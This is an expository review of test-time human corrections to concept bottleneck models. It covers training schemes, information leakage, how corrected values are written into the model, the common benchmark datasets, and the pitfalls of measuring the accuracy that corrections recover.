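# Test-time human intervention on predicted concepts

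## The models that allow a correction, and what a correction is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes its decision in two stages. The first stage predicts a list of properties that a person could check, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. The second stage computes the decision from that list alone, so a person can change an entry while the model is in use and have the decision recomputed. Most papers call this correction a test-time intervention or a concept intervention.

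*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a correction with a radiologist who grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis together with such a model. The model lists a bone spur, but she looks at the film, recognises the spur as an imaging artefact, and changes the entry. The second stage runs again and the arthritis grade changes. The image and the network's weights stay the same.

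### Two functions and three ways to train them

Let x be the input, c the vector of its k true concept values, and y the correct label. The concept encoder g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The task predictor f maps those values to the decision, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). Task accuracy is how well f(g(x)) predicts y, and concept accuracy is how well g(x) predicts c, averaged over the concepts.

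g usually contains nearly all of the network's parameters. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network as g and a single linear layer as f. An ordinary network is easy to convert by resizing a layer to k neurons and adding a loss term that ties each neuron to one concept. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training images with concepts, which they need in addition to their task labels.

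Corrections depend on reasonably accurate concept predictions. If the "bone spur" neuron does not track bone spurs, f has learnt to use that neuron for something else, and setting it to the correct value for bone spurs may not have a sensible effect. High concept accuracy on held-out images is evidence that the neurons track their concepts, though g can also achieve it by using a spurious cue that accompanies the concept in the dataset.

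Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit the two functions. In the table, L is the task loss (the gap between the predicted and correct labels) and D is the concept loss, summed over concepts.

| Training scheme | g minimises | f minimises | Concept values that f receives in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | D(g(x), c) | L(f(c), y) | the true ones |
| Sequential | D(g(x), c), first | L(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed | g's predictions |
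| Joint | L(f(g(x)), y) + λ·D(g(x), c) | the same sum, together with g | g's predictions, while g is still changing |

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

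The last column matters most for corrections. Under every training scheme, f receives predicted concept values at inference, and a correction replaces some of them with true ones. An independently trained f has been fitted only to true values, so each correction brings its input closer to its training data. A sequentially or jointly trained f has been fitted to g's predictions, including their quirks, so a correction gives it a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

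Without corrections, joint training gave the most accurate bottleneck model on birds. It misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. An ordinary network with no concept loss misclassified 17.5%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 for both the joint and the sequential model, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for the ordinary network.

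### Soft values, hard values and information that gets past the concepts

A concept such as "has a red wing" is either true or false of a bird, but g outputs a number. The input to f can be the raw score (a logit), the corresponding probability between 0 and 1 (a soft value), or a 0 or 1 obtained by cutting the probability at 0.5 (a hard value). Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also tried a method between the two, which draws several random 0/1 vectors from the probabilities and averages the resulting decisions. The words "hard" and "soft" sometimes imply a training scheme as well. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard CBM" only for independently trained models and "soft CBM" only for jointly trained ones.

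Leakage is information about the task that predicted concept values carry beyond what the true concepts carry. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. They removed every four and five, then trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false of every remaining image, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones, and a predictor should have scored 50%. A network that received g's soft values scored 69%. The training was sequential, so the task had no influence on g. The soft values still carried task information because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary, and that distance partly indicates where the image sits among the others. Similarly, in a bird model, a value of 0.2 rather than 0.1 for "red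 wing" may help f identify a species even though neither bird has a red wing.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models (2024)* measures leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that soft values ĉ give about the label y once the hard values c are known. Parisini and colleagues separate leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts, as when the value for "red wing" also gives information about the beak. They hold that a hard CBM cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random cuts through the input space, captured more about the data than one might expect. The two positions are compatible because the information in the random-cut case is in the true concept values, so it does not count as leakage under the definition above. Anyone who read meaning into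 those concepts would still be misled.

A concept set is incomplete when the true concepts do not fully determine the label. For example, if two bird species differ only in beak length and no concept describes it, no f that works from the true concepts can separate them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a set as complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X gives almost no further information about the label Y once the concepts C are known. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness normal in practice, since concept labels are costly and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need.

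An incomplete set of concepts encourages leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task whose label was "at least two of these three concepts are true" and gave the model only two of the three. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), while a jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. The bottleneck's numbers for those two concepts also carried information about the third, which could be partly recovered from either number.

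A residual pathway is a more open solution that gives f a second input. The decision becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of activations with no assigned meaning. On a bird task cut down to 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga reports 47.6% task accuracy for an independent CBM and 73.3% for a model with 500 such activations, trained with an added penalty on errors made when all concepts are corrected. The drawback is that correcting a concept no longer corrects everything f uses. When the radiologist deletes the bone spur from the list, ψ(x) may still encode the bright patch that g mistook for one, and f may still use it. Koh and colleagues also note that one cannot cleanly change a single concept when a side channel may represent it too. They left the remedy to future work, and suggested regularising the side channel or training it adversarially so that it does not use the existing concepts.

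Researchers disagree about how much leakage to tolerate. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records, so training may lead the model to encode that information in the number for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation in a way unrelated to the grade's clinical meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage is inaccurate, and that leaked information does little harm if it is stored where a correction does not overwrite it. His case is stronger for models that keep concept and residual separate than for a plain soft bottleneck, where a single number encodes both.

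### What a correction changes

To correct a chosen set of concepts S, one builds a new vector with the true values for the concepts in S and g's predictions for the others, then computes f on that vector. How one writes a true value into the vector depends on whether f takes probabilities, logits or a richer representation. A person can also make a correction when there is no error to fix. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a radiologist could tell the model that bone spurs are present before it has processed the film, a hint she has no practical way to give in pixels.

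An intervention on a predicted concept changes a number inside the model, whereas an intervention in causal inference changes something in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, so inducing swelling in a healthy patient would not give that patient arthritis. A model can still use swelling as evidence, and replacing a wrong "no swelling" with the truth can still make its predicted grade more accurate. Similarly, if the grade drops when someone deletes the bone spur from the predicted concepts, that shows how f uses bone spurs, but it is not evidence that surgery to remove the spur would help.

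A correction applies to one input and does not change the model's weights, so the same artefact in the next patient's film will produce the same mistake unless someone updates the weights. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from corrections.

A model that predicts concepts can be corrected through them only if its label depends on those predictions. A multi-task network computes the label and the concepts as separate outputs from shared internal features, so editing the concepts does not change the label, however accurate the concept predictions are. In the bird experiment, the multi-task network still had the lowest error of all the models before any correction, at 16.2%, against 19.9% for the joint bottleneck, which does accept corrections.

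### From attributes to bottlenecks

The two-stage design predates its name. In 2009 Neeraj Kumar and colleagues used describable attributes to recognise faces, and Christoph Lampert and colleagues used attributes to identify kinds of animal absent from the training images. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than such systems, and researchers then used the approach mainly for problems with very few training examples.

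Systems also asked people for input at inference before the modern models. In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop (2010)*, Steve Branson and colleagues built a visual game of twenty questions that identified birds from a photograph and a series of answers. Most people cannot name a bird species on sight, but, as the survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision (2016)* explains, they can answer "Is the bird's belly black?". The system combined these answers with the output of an image classifier. It assumed that people's error rates do not depend on the picture and that their answers are independent of one another. A follow-up by Wah, Branson and colleagues, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, also let the user click on parts of the object. This approach works only where the questions are easier than the task, and the survey notes that for some subjects,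 such as closely related trees, people struggle with the attributes too.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2010 method as a statistical model of which answers people tend to give for each species. An answer shifts the odds between species but does not replace a concept prediction, as a correction does. Koh and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2020. They trained a deep network with a concept layer, let a simulated expert overwrite entries in that layer, and found that accuracy rose on both the bird and knee tasks.

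### Four datasets and what their labels mean

Most later experiments use an oracle, a simulated human who always returns the concept value recorded in the dataset, so what counts as a true correction depends on who recorded that value and how.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise marked 312 yes/no attributes, one worker per annotation, and the results were noisy. Workers differed, for example, on whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the majority value. They kept the 112 attributes that were true of at least ten species, and these fall into 28 groups such as wing colour. Shin and colleagues show a problem with these per-class labels using the black tern, which has black underparts in most of the photographs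 and white ones in a few. For those few, an oracle changes the model's value to black, which is wrong for the photograph. Per-class labels also make CUB unusually favourable to corrections, because every corrected value is a fact about the species, which is what the model has to predict.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) supplies knee x-rays with labels for each image. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to four levels. After dropping rare concepts, they kept ten graded ones, which describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space or sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee. The filter removed calcification, although the paper's main text lists it as a concept. One radiologist read most of the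 concepts, while two read the grade and the joint space. Patients who never reached a grade of 2 received no reading for most concepts, and those values are assumed to be zero. Chauhan and colleagues prepared the data differently and list about 40,300 x-rays, so results reported on OAI do not always use the same images.

*CheXpert (2019)* is by far the largest of the four, with 224,316 chest x-rays of 65,240 patients. Each image has its own labels, but software produced them by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 observations, and it also recorded where a report was uncertain. Chauhan and colleagues turned the dataset into a bottleneck task in which a model predicts 13 yes/no concepts and uses them to classify the x-ray as normal or abnormal. They say a layperson could recognise some of the concepts, such as a fracture or a support device, while others need a nurse, a physician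 or a radiologist.

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of skin disease images. One dermatologist labelled each of 3,230 images from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection, and 656 from a second collection, for 48 clinical terms such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion". Only 22 of the terms apply to at least 50 of the Fitzpatrick images, and Shin and colleagues used those 22 to predict whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Dermatologists did not always agree on the labels. A second dermatologist who saw the existing labels agreed with 97.6% of them, and two others who labelled images from scratch agreed 94% of the time.

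## How a correction is written into the model

After the model makes an ordinary prediction, a person or a policy picks one of the predicted concepts, and the person gives its value. The software overwrites the predicted value and runs f again. The person can then accept the new decision or correct another concept, with earlier corrections left in place.

Only f has to run again after a correction, so the recomputation takes very little time. Shin and colleagues timed their bird model on a single graphics card at about 18.7 milliseconds for g and 0.03 milliseconds for f. From the annotation times recorded in CUB, they estimated that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, so nearly all the waiting in such a session is for the person.

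### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that f is a linear layer that computes a logit for "severe arthritis" from three concepts:

logit = −3 + 3·spur + 2.5·narrowing + 0.5·calcification

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability, and the model predicts severe arthritis when the probability is above 0.5. For one film, g predicts 0.30 for a bone spur, 0.90 for joint space narrowing and 0.50 for calcification. The film shows narrowing but no bone spur or calcification. A radiologist corrects the concepts one at a time.

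| Stage | Spur | Narrowing | Calcification | Logit | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g's predictions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | severe |
| Spur corrected | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 | not severe |
| Narrowing corrected | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.44 | not severe |
| Calcification corrected | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.38 | not severe |

The first correction flips the decision, although g had already predicted a spur with a probability of only 0.30. That value added 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 to the logit, and writing 0 removes it. A hard CBM would have rounded 0.30 down to 0 before f received it, so the same answer from the radiologist would have changed nothing. The second correction confirms g's prediction but still raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.44, because f now receives 1 instead of 0.90.

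When f is linear, a correction moves the logit by the concept's weight times the gap between the predicted and true values. Calcification had the least certain prediction of the three, but correcting it moves the logit by only 0.25 because its weight is small, so it matters which concept is corrected first. When f is not linear, as with the three-layer network that Koh and colleagues used for knee x-rays, the effect of a correction also depends on the values of the other concepts.

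On the x-rays, a correction replaces the number g predicts for a concept with the radiologist's grade. This is simple because both are on the same scale. Koh and colleagues rescaled every graded concept to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training set.

### When the task predictor takes logits

In the bird models that Koh and colleagues trained sequentially or jointly, f takes a logit for each concept. The true value of a yes/no concept has no finite logit, because a probability of 1 corresponds to plus infinity and a probability of 0 to minus infinity. Using the 0 or 1 label itself as the logit would be wrong, because a logit of 0 stands for a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 1 for about 0.73. In the arthritis example, writing the radiologist's "no spur" as a logit of 0 would raise the model's spur probability from 0.30 to 0.50.

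Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by replacing its logit with a percentile of the logits that the concept predictor g produced for that concept across the training set. They used the 5th percentile for a false concept and the 95th for a true one. Both values lie within the range that the label predictor f was trained on, at the end that usually matches the concept's true value.

They describe this rule as ad hoc and the choice of percentile as arbitrary. The rule is weaker for rare concepts. The rarest bird attributes are true of only about 5% of the photographs. If g ranks the photographs well, the 95th percentile for such an attribute falls near the boundary between birds that have it and birds that lack it, so the value meant to indicate "present" is a borderline score. For an attribute that half the birds share, the same rule gives a score that clearly indicates "present".

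The rule also has to be extended when a concept has more than two values. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, built bottlenecks for restaurant and movie reviews, where a concept such as "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown. They corrected a concept by setting it to the 95th percentile of its activations for positive, the 5th for negative and the 50th for unknown. The median is a neutral value only if the training reviews are balanced. If most of them praise the food, the median activation comes from a review that praises it, so correcting the concept to "unknown" sets it to mild approval.

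A cleaner solution is to give f probabilities, so that a correction can write 0 or 1 directly. Koh and colleagues trained a second joint bird model this way, with the same weight on the concept loss. Corrections improved it more than they improved the model that took logits. However, it misclassified 22.4% of the photographs before any correction, compared with 19.9% for the logit version. The team suspects that the sigmoid function, which maps every score to between 0 and 1, makes the network harder to train. The higher error rate also affects photographs that nobody corrects, so using probabilities is worthwhile only where people will correct often. An independently trained f doesn't have this problem, because its training inputs were already 0s and 1s.

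### Changing the mix in a concept embedding model

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves room for information that the named concepts miss. For every input, the network computes two vectors per concept. One, c⁺, represents the concept as active, and the other, c⁻, represents it as inactive. A small scoring network turns the pair into a probability p̂, and f receives the mixture

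p̂·c⁺ + (1 − p̂)·c⁻

A correction replaces p̂ with the true value, which makes the mixture equal to one of the two vectors. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced the design, gives the example of a model predicting 0.1 for a concept that an expert knows to be active. f receives 0.1·c⁺ + 0.9·c⁻ before the correction and c⁺ alone afterwards. If c⁺ were (2, 0) and c⁻ were (0, 1), the mixture would change from (0.2, 0.9) to (2, 0).

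The same operation covers ordinary bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write it with a mask μ, where μᵢ is 1 if the person has answered for concept i and 0 otherwise. The mixing weight for concept i becomes

μᵢ·cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)·p̂ᵢ

which is the true value cᵢ for an answered concept and the prediction p̂ᵢ for any other. Setting c⁺ to the number 1 and c⁻ to the number 0 turns the mixture back into a single probability, and the rule becomes the replacement used in the arthritis example.

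A mixing weight always runs from 0 to 1, so this edit needs no percentiles. The vector f receives after the correction still depends on the input, though, because the network computes c⁺ and c⁻ from the image. If a radiologist marks a spur as present on two films, f receives two different "spur present" vectors, and each may carry other information from its film. Two later designs reduce this dependence. *V-CEM* (2025) lets the edit write a learned vector that is the same for every input, and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) shrinks the input-specific part of the vector when an input looks unlike the training data.

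### Scores from vision-language models

Some newer bottlenecks take their concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learnt from image-caption pairs to score how well an image matches a text. The concept values in these bottlenecks are activations with no fixed upper limit, so a label of "true" does not correspond to any particular number.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested several ways to write a correction into a concept bottleneck model. Their model has two concept layers on top of CLIP. One turns an image into a vector of concept activations, and the other does the same for the name of each candidate class. Negative activations become zero. To score a class, the model multiplies the two vectors concept by concept, adds up the five largest products, and divides by the lengths of the vectors. Because of that division, raising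 one concept's activation also reduces the relative weight of all the others.

The most literal correction replaces the image's whole vector with its labels, 1 for each concept marked present and 0 for the rest. Another edit adds an offset to the concepts marked present and leaves the rest unchanged. Shi and colleagues based the offset on δ, the 90th percentile of the positive image activations. It was 6.60 for their model of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 2.24 for their bird model. The table gives accuracy on both test sets and, for ImageNet, the share of wrong decisions that each edit corrected and the share of right decisions that it made wrong.

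| Edit to the image's concept vector | ImageNet accuracy | Wrong decisions fixed | Right decisions spoiled | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | – | – | 76.5% |
| Replace all values with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% | 58.6% |
| Keep concepts marked present, set the rest to 0 | 50.7% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| Add 0.5δ to concepts marked present | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | 83.2% |
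| Add δ | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 77.2% |
| Add 2δ | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 71.7% |

Writing 0s and 1s discards the differences in strength between concepts and treats every concept that the labels miss as absent. Shi and colleagues cite both as reasons for the collapse. The larger offsets fix more mistakes on ImageNet but turn many more correct decisions into wrong ones, so the best size must be found by trial on each model. To check that the gain came from the right concepts, Shi and colleagues shuffled which concepts received the offset, and accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB.

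The gain from the small offset may still overstate what a person could add. The concept labels come from an object detector, and for each training image Shi and colleagues asked the detector only about concepts listed for that image's class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the offset can be applied only to concepts on the correct class's list, which reveals part of the answer. One of their own checks suggests this could matter a great deal. In a version of the ImageNet model with 81.9% accuracy, deleting every concept outside the list for the image's class raised accuracy to 86.5%, without any judgement about what the image showed.

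An offset can only mark a concept as present. Shi and colleagues removed a concept by setting its activation to zero. Their model had labelled one photograph "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. They made the change in the vector for the class "barbershop", so the concept could no longer add to that class's score. Unlike the corrections above, this edits the description of the class, not that of the image. If the edit were kept for later photographs, the model would also lose a useful clue for recognising real barbershops with signs.

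Ordinary networks, with no concept layer at all, have no entry to overwrite, so a correction there has to edit hidden activations.

### Answering for a whole group at once

Many concepts in CUB are alternative answers to the same question. Koh and colleagues grouped concepts whose names begin the same way, such as "has_back_pattern::solid" and "has_back_pattern::striped". They assumed that a person asked about a bird's wing colour would name the colour rather than answer yes or no for each colour. One answer therefore overwrites the predictions for the whole group. If g predicts 0.6 for red wings, 0.5 for black and 0.1 for white, the answer "black" changes these values to 0, 1 and 0. Correcting only the value for black would leave red at 0.6, so the input to f would indicate that the wings were black and probably red as well.

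A group in CUB holds four concepts on average, so whether group answers save effort depends on whether one counts questions or overwritten entries. When Shin and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, halving the task error took 43 single concepts or 11 groups, which overwrite about the same number of entries. When they started with the concepts that g was least sure of, it took 12 single concepts or 7 groups (about 28 concepts), so correcting by group took fewer questions but overwrote more than twice as many entries.

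Shin and colleagues conclude that correcting concepts in groups is generally less effective than correcting them individually for the same effort, since concepts in one group tend to repeat each other's information. They add that it could still be efficient if the concepts in a group exclude one another. This is close to how a person would describe a bird, since naming a wing colour probably takes little longer than confirming one. Correcting a group changes only the concepts in that group, so other concepts that tend to occur with black wings keep their predicted values unless another method updates them.

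### When the person cannot see the concept

A photograph taken from the front may hide a bird's back, so a person looking at it cannot report the back's pattern. The simulated oracle can still supply the pattern, because the per-class labels record one for every photograph of the species. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid corrections that no real person could make, and CUB records which parts are visible in each image. The main text of their paper describes replacing a prediction only if the concept is visible. The appendix describes a different rule, which sets the corrected value of an invisible concept to 0 regardless of the species' label.

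The first rule leaves the prediction alone and adds no information, while the second writes 0, which marks the feature as absent in the input to f. Shin and colleagues tested the second rule on CUB photographs for which g had predicted every concept correctly. Even though there was nothing to correct, the task error kept rising as they intervened on more concepts, and it ended at more than seven times its starting value.

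In their example, a black tern's wings are out of view, so the rule sets "wing colour: black" to 0, although the species has black wings. This does so much damage because Koh and colleagues used the visibility records only at inference, so during training a black tern with hidden wings still carried the label "black wings". Both g and f learnt from those labels, and g may infer the wing colour from the rest of the bird. In that case, the zero replaces a correct prediction with a false value. If the experiments of Koh and colleagues followed the appendix, their results understate how much corrections can help on birds.

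Shin and colleagues advise against setting invisible concepts to zero. The mask in the formula from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues is a simple way to follow this advice, because an unanswered concept has μᵢ = 0 and keeps its prediction, whatever placeholder its slot contains.

Automatic labels can also cause the same confusion between "not recorded" and "absent". Shi and colleagues had people check concepts that their model activated strongly but that the detector had never been used to look for. The reviewers judged 72.9% of the sampled concepts to be present in the image, so a correction that set all of them to zero would have been wrong for most of them.

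## Measuring how much accuracy corrections recover

Researchers measure the benefit of corrections with an intervention curve, which plots a model's test error against the number of corrected concepts. An oracle supplies the corrections, so the procedure needs no human participants. Researchers first run the model on every test input and record the error with no corrections. They then choose an order for the concepts, replace the first concept's predicted value with the dataset's value on every input, rerun f and record the new error. They repeat this with two concepts corrected, then three, until all k are corrected. When the order is random, they usually average over several runs.

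The curve starts at the model's error without corrections, which is the error that matters for every input that nobody corrects. The slope shows how much each further answer reduces the error, which depends on how many mistakes g makes, how heavily f relies on the concepts involved, and the order of the questions.

At the end of the curve, the oracle has replaced every concept, so a plain bottleneck computes f(c) and g no longer affects the decision. The end therefore measures how well the concepts determine the label and how well f has learnt that relation. Improving g lowers the start of the curve but doesn't move the end, unless it also changes f. Models with a residual pathway or concept embeddings are an exception, because their fully corrected decision still depends on the input.

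The area under the curve condenses it into one number. If Eⱼ is the error after j corrections, the area is

(E₀/2 + E₁ + … + Eₖ₋₁ + Eₖ/2) / k

which is roughly the average error over all possible numbers of corrections. Two very different models can have the same area, as in this invented example with four concepts.

| Model | 0 corrected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
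| B | 12% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 11% |

Model A is better if someone will check every concept, and model B is better if people will correct at most two. The area under the curve gives equal weight to every number of corrections, although only the first few points of the curve apply to a person who corrects two of the 112 bird attributes in CUB.

A curve also shows only the net effect of corrections. When Shi and colleagues added their small offset to the concepts marked present, they fixed about 3,750 wrong ImageNet decisions and spoiled about 1,090 right ones. A curve would show this as a gain of about 2,660 images out of 50,000. On birds, the same edit fixed 60.7% of the wrong decisions and spoiled 9.9% of the right ones. Anyone deciding whether to let users edit a model's concepts would want to know both how many decisions the edits fix and how many they spoil.

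### The first curves, for knees and birds

Later work builds on the 2020 experiments by Koh and colleagues. For the knee x-rays, they corrected each concept on its own in a validation set, ranked the concepts by how much this improved the predicted grade, and corrected concepts in that order on every test image. Correcting the first two reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, well below the ordinary network's 0.441.

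Because a single radiologist supplied most of the corrected values, Koh and colleagues say this result hints that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that showing this would require careful studies with people.

On the x-rays, independent training had the highest error of the three training schemes without corrections, but the lowest once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. On the birds, the independent model again gained the most from corrections, but without them it was about as accurate as the sequential model. Corrections did not improve the joint model, which had the lowest starting error. Koh and colleagues suspect that their percentile rule for writing corrections as logits was part of the problem.

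The bird curves also fell slowly at first, and a large gain required several concept groups. Koh and colleagues asked about the groups in random order, so many of the answers were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

Two further experiments on the x-rays showed that a model's starting accuracy does not predict how much corrections will help. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very low weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01 instead of 1). Its concept values tracked the true concepts less closely, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error.

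Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy were similar before any correction, but the linear version gained less from corrections, even with independent training, where f had learned from true concept values. They could not explain the difference. One possibility, which they did not test, is that the severity grade depends on combinations of findings that a weighted sum cannot express. This limitation might hardly matter while f receives g's imprecise predictions, but it would reduce accuracy once the concept values were exact.

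### Why some curves stop well above zero

When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to 0% on CUB but remained at about 29% on SkinCon, where the model uses 22 concepts to classify lesions as benign or malignant. Because 87% of the SkinCon images belong to one class, the SkinCon figure is the average of the error rates for the two classes. A model that always predicted the more common class would have a 50% error on this measure.

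Real datasets differ in too many ways to show what causes such a gap, so Shin and colleagues generated artificial data. They used 100 yes/no concepts and 100 classes, with 100 examples of each class. About 80% of the concept values were false, as in CUB. They paired the classes, gave both classes in a pair the same concept values, and then flipped one concept for the first class and a different one for the second, so the two differed in exactly two concepts. Each input was a random linear mixture of its class's concept values plus noise. They then changed one property of the data at a time, and the oracle corrected g's most uncertain concept predictions first.

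| Change to the data | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More noise in the input | Higher start. Halving the error took 2 corrections with moderate noise and 17 with extreme noise. |
| Some concepts hidden from the model | Higher end. With half the concepts hidden, about 13% error remained after every other concept was corrected, compared with 0% when none were hidden. |
| Concept values that vary within a class | Higher start and higher end. |
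| Ten similar classes in a group instead of one | Higher end, but halving the error took 5 corrections instead of 12. |

Corrections can fix the errors that noise causes in g's predictions. When concepts are hidden, however, correcting the remaining ones cannot supply the missing information. Variation within a class makes even correct concept values a less reliable guide to the label. Accuracy improves faster when classes are similar, probably because a few answers are enough to tell a class from its near neighbours.

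Hidden concepts and variation probably both affect SkinCon. Its labels describe individual images, so two malignant lesions can have different concept values. The experiment also used only 22 of the dataset's 48 clinical terms. Shin and colleagues also suspect the limited set of concepts is partly responsible, but they did not test this on SkinCon itself.

Giving f hard concept values of 0 or 1 led to a higher starting error than giving it soft probabilities, but the gap closed quickly as the oracle corrected the most uncertain concepts. With independent training, the gap must close eventually, because the two inputs are the same 0s and 1s once every concept is corrected.

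### When the answers reveal the class

The 0% error on CUB is less impressive than it looks, because Shin and colleagues used majority-voted labels, which give every photograph of a species the same concept vector. The 200 species therefore supply at most 200 different vectors. An independently trained f learns from these vectors, and a fully corrected test photograph gives it one of them again. The error can then reach zero as long as no two species share a vector and f has learnt to tell them apart.

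Eight perfectly chosen yes/no questions could in principle identify one species out of 200, since log₂(200) is about 7.6. Real attributes do not divide the species evenly enough for that, but each answer from the oracle still rules out species, even when the feature is not visible in the photograph.

Shin and colleagues skipped the majority vote and trained a model on CUB's original labels, which describe individual photographs. They also used a larger f that could learn more complex relations. Correcting concepts in random order, or starting with g's least certain predictions, did not reduce the task error. Even when they used the true labels to find and correct g's worst mistakes first, the error began to rise after about ten corrections.

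Neither version of CUB shows how much accuracy a person's corrections would recover. The original labels are noisy, so some of the oracle's "corrections" were probably wrong. The majority vote removes much of that noise, but the resulting labels describe the species rather than the individual bird. A person looking at a photograph would give answers somewhere between the two sets of labels.

The vote also affects unusual birds, such as the few black terns with white underparts. With majority-voted labels, a model tends to identify such a bird correctly only if it predicts the wrong colour, so a correction helps only if it enters that wrong colour. Shin and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with people, using the example of a model that predicts occupations, has race as one of its concepts, and is trained on data in which most physicians are white. The majority vote would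 record every physician as white, so the model might recognise an Asian physician only after someone "corrected" their race to white. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the example may be exaggerated, but a method in which false answers about minorities improve accuracy would be a serious problem in such an application.

Any experiment that uses the true class to choose the corrected concept gives the model a hint about that class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) chooses the concept it injects this way, so an improvement may come from the hint rather than from information about the image.

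The knee labels may also reveal part of the answer, though less directly. When the oracle gives "no bone spur" for a patient who never reached a severity grade of 2, that value was assumed from the grade, which the model has to predict. These patients probably had few bone spurs, so most of these labels may be accurate, but a radiologist who had not seen the grade might sometimes have disagreed.

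These problems matter because much of the research relies on a few datasets. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, 15 used SkinCon and six used the knee x-rays.

### Controls

A useful check is to apply corrections where they should have no effect. Shin and colleagues did this on photographs without concept mistakes, which revealed the problem with setting invisible concepts to zero.

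Another check is to shuffle the concept labels, as Shi and colleagues did with their offset. Each of their five random shuffles kept the number of concepts marked present in each image and the overall mix of rare and common concepts. Accuracy was 6.0 percentage points higher with correct labels than with shuffled ones on ImageNet (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 6.2) and 29.6 points higher on CUB. The improvement therefore depended on which concepts received the offset.

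The 29.6 points overstate the benefit on birds, however. Shuffled labels strengthen false concepts, which made the model much less accurate than it was with no edit. Correct labels gained only 6.7 points over the unedited model.

Shuffling also cannot show whether the labels reveal the class, because it removes that information along with everything else. The labels would reveal the class here if Shi and colleagues labelled each test image only with concepts from its class's list. A better test would swap labels between images of the same class. If accuracy rose almost as much with another image's labels, most of the gain would come from knowing the class. Swapping would change nothing on the majority-voted version of CUB, because all photographs of a species already have identical labels.

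### A benchmark with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues avoid many of these problems by generating data from a rule they wrote, so they can vary the input format, the choice of concepts, the quality of the labels and the accuracy of whoever makes the corrections, while knowing which concepts determine the answer. They propose comparing a corrected model's accuracy with that of an ordinary network, as well as with its own accuracy before correction. A bottleneck might improve a great deal with corrections and still be less accurate than the ordinary network.

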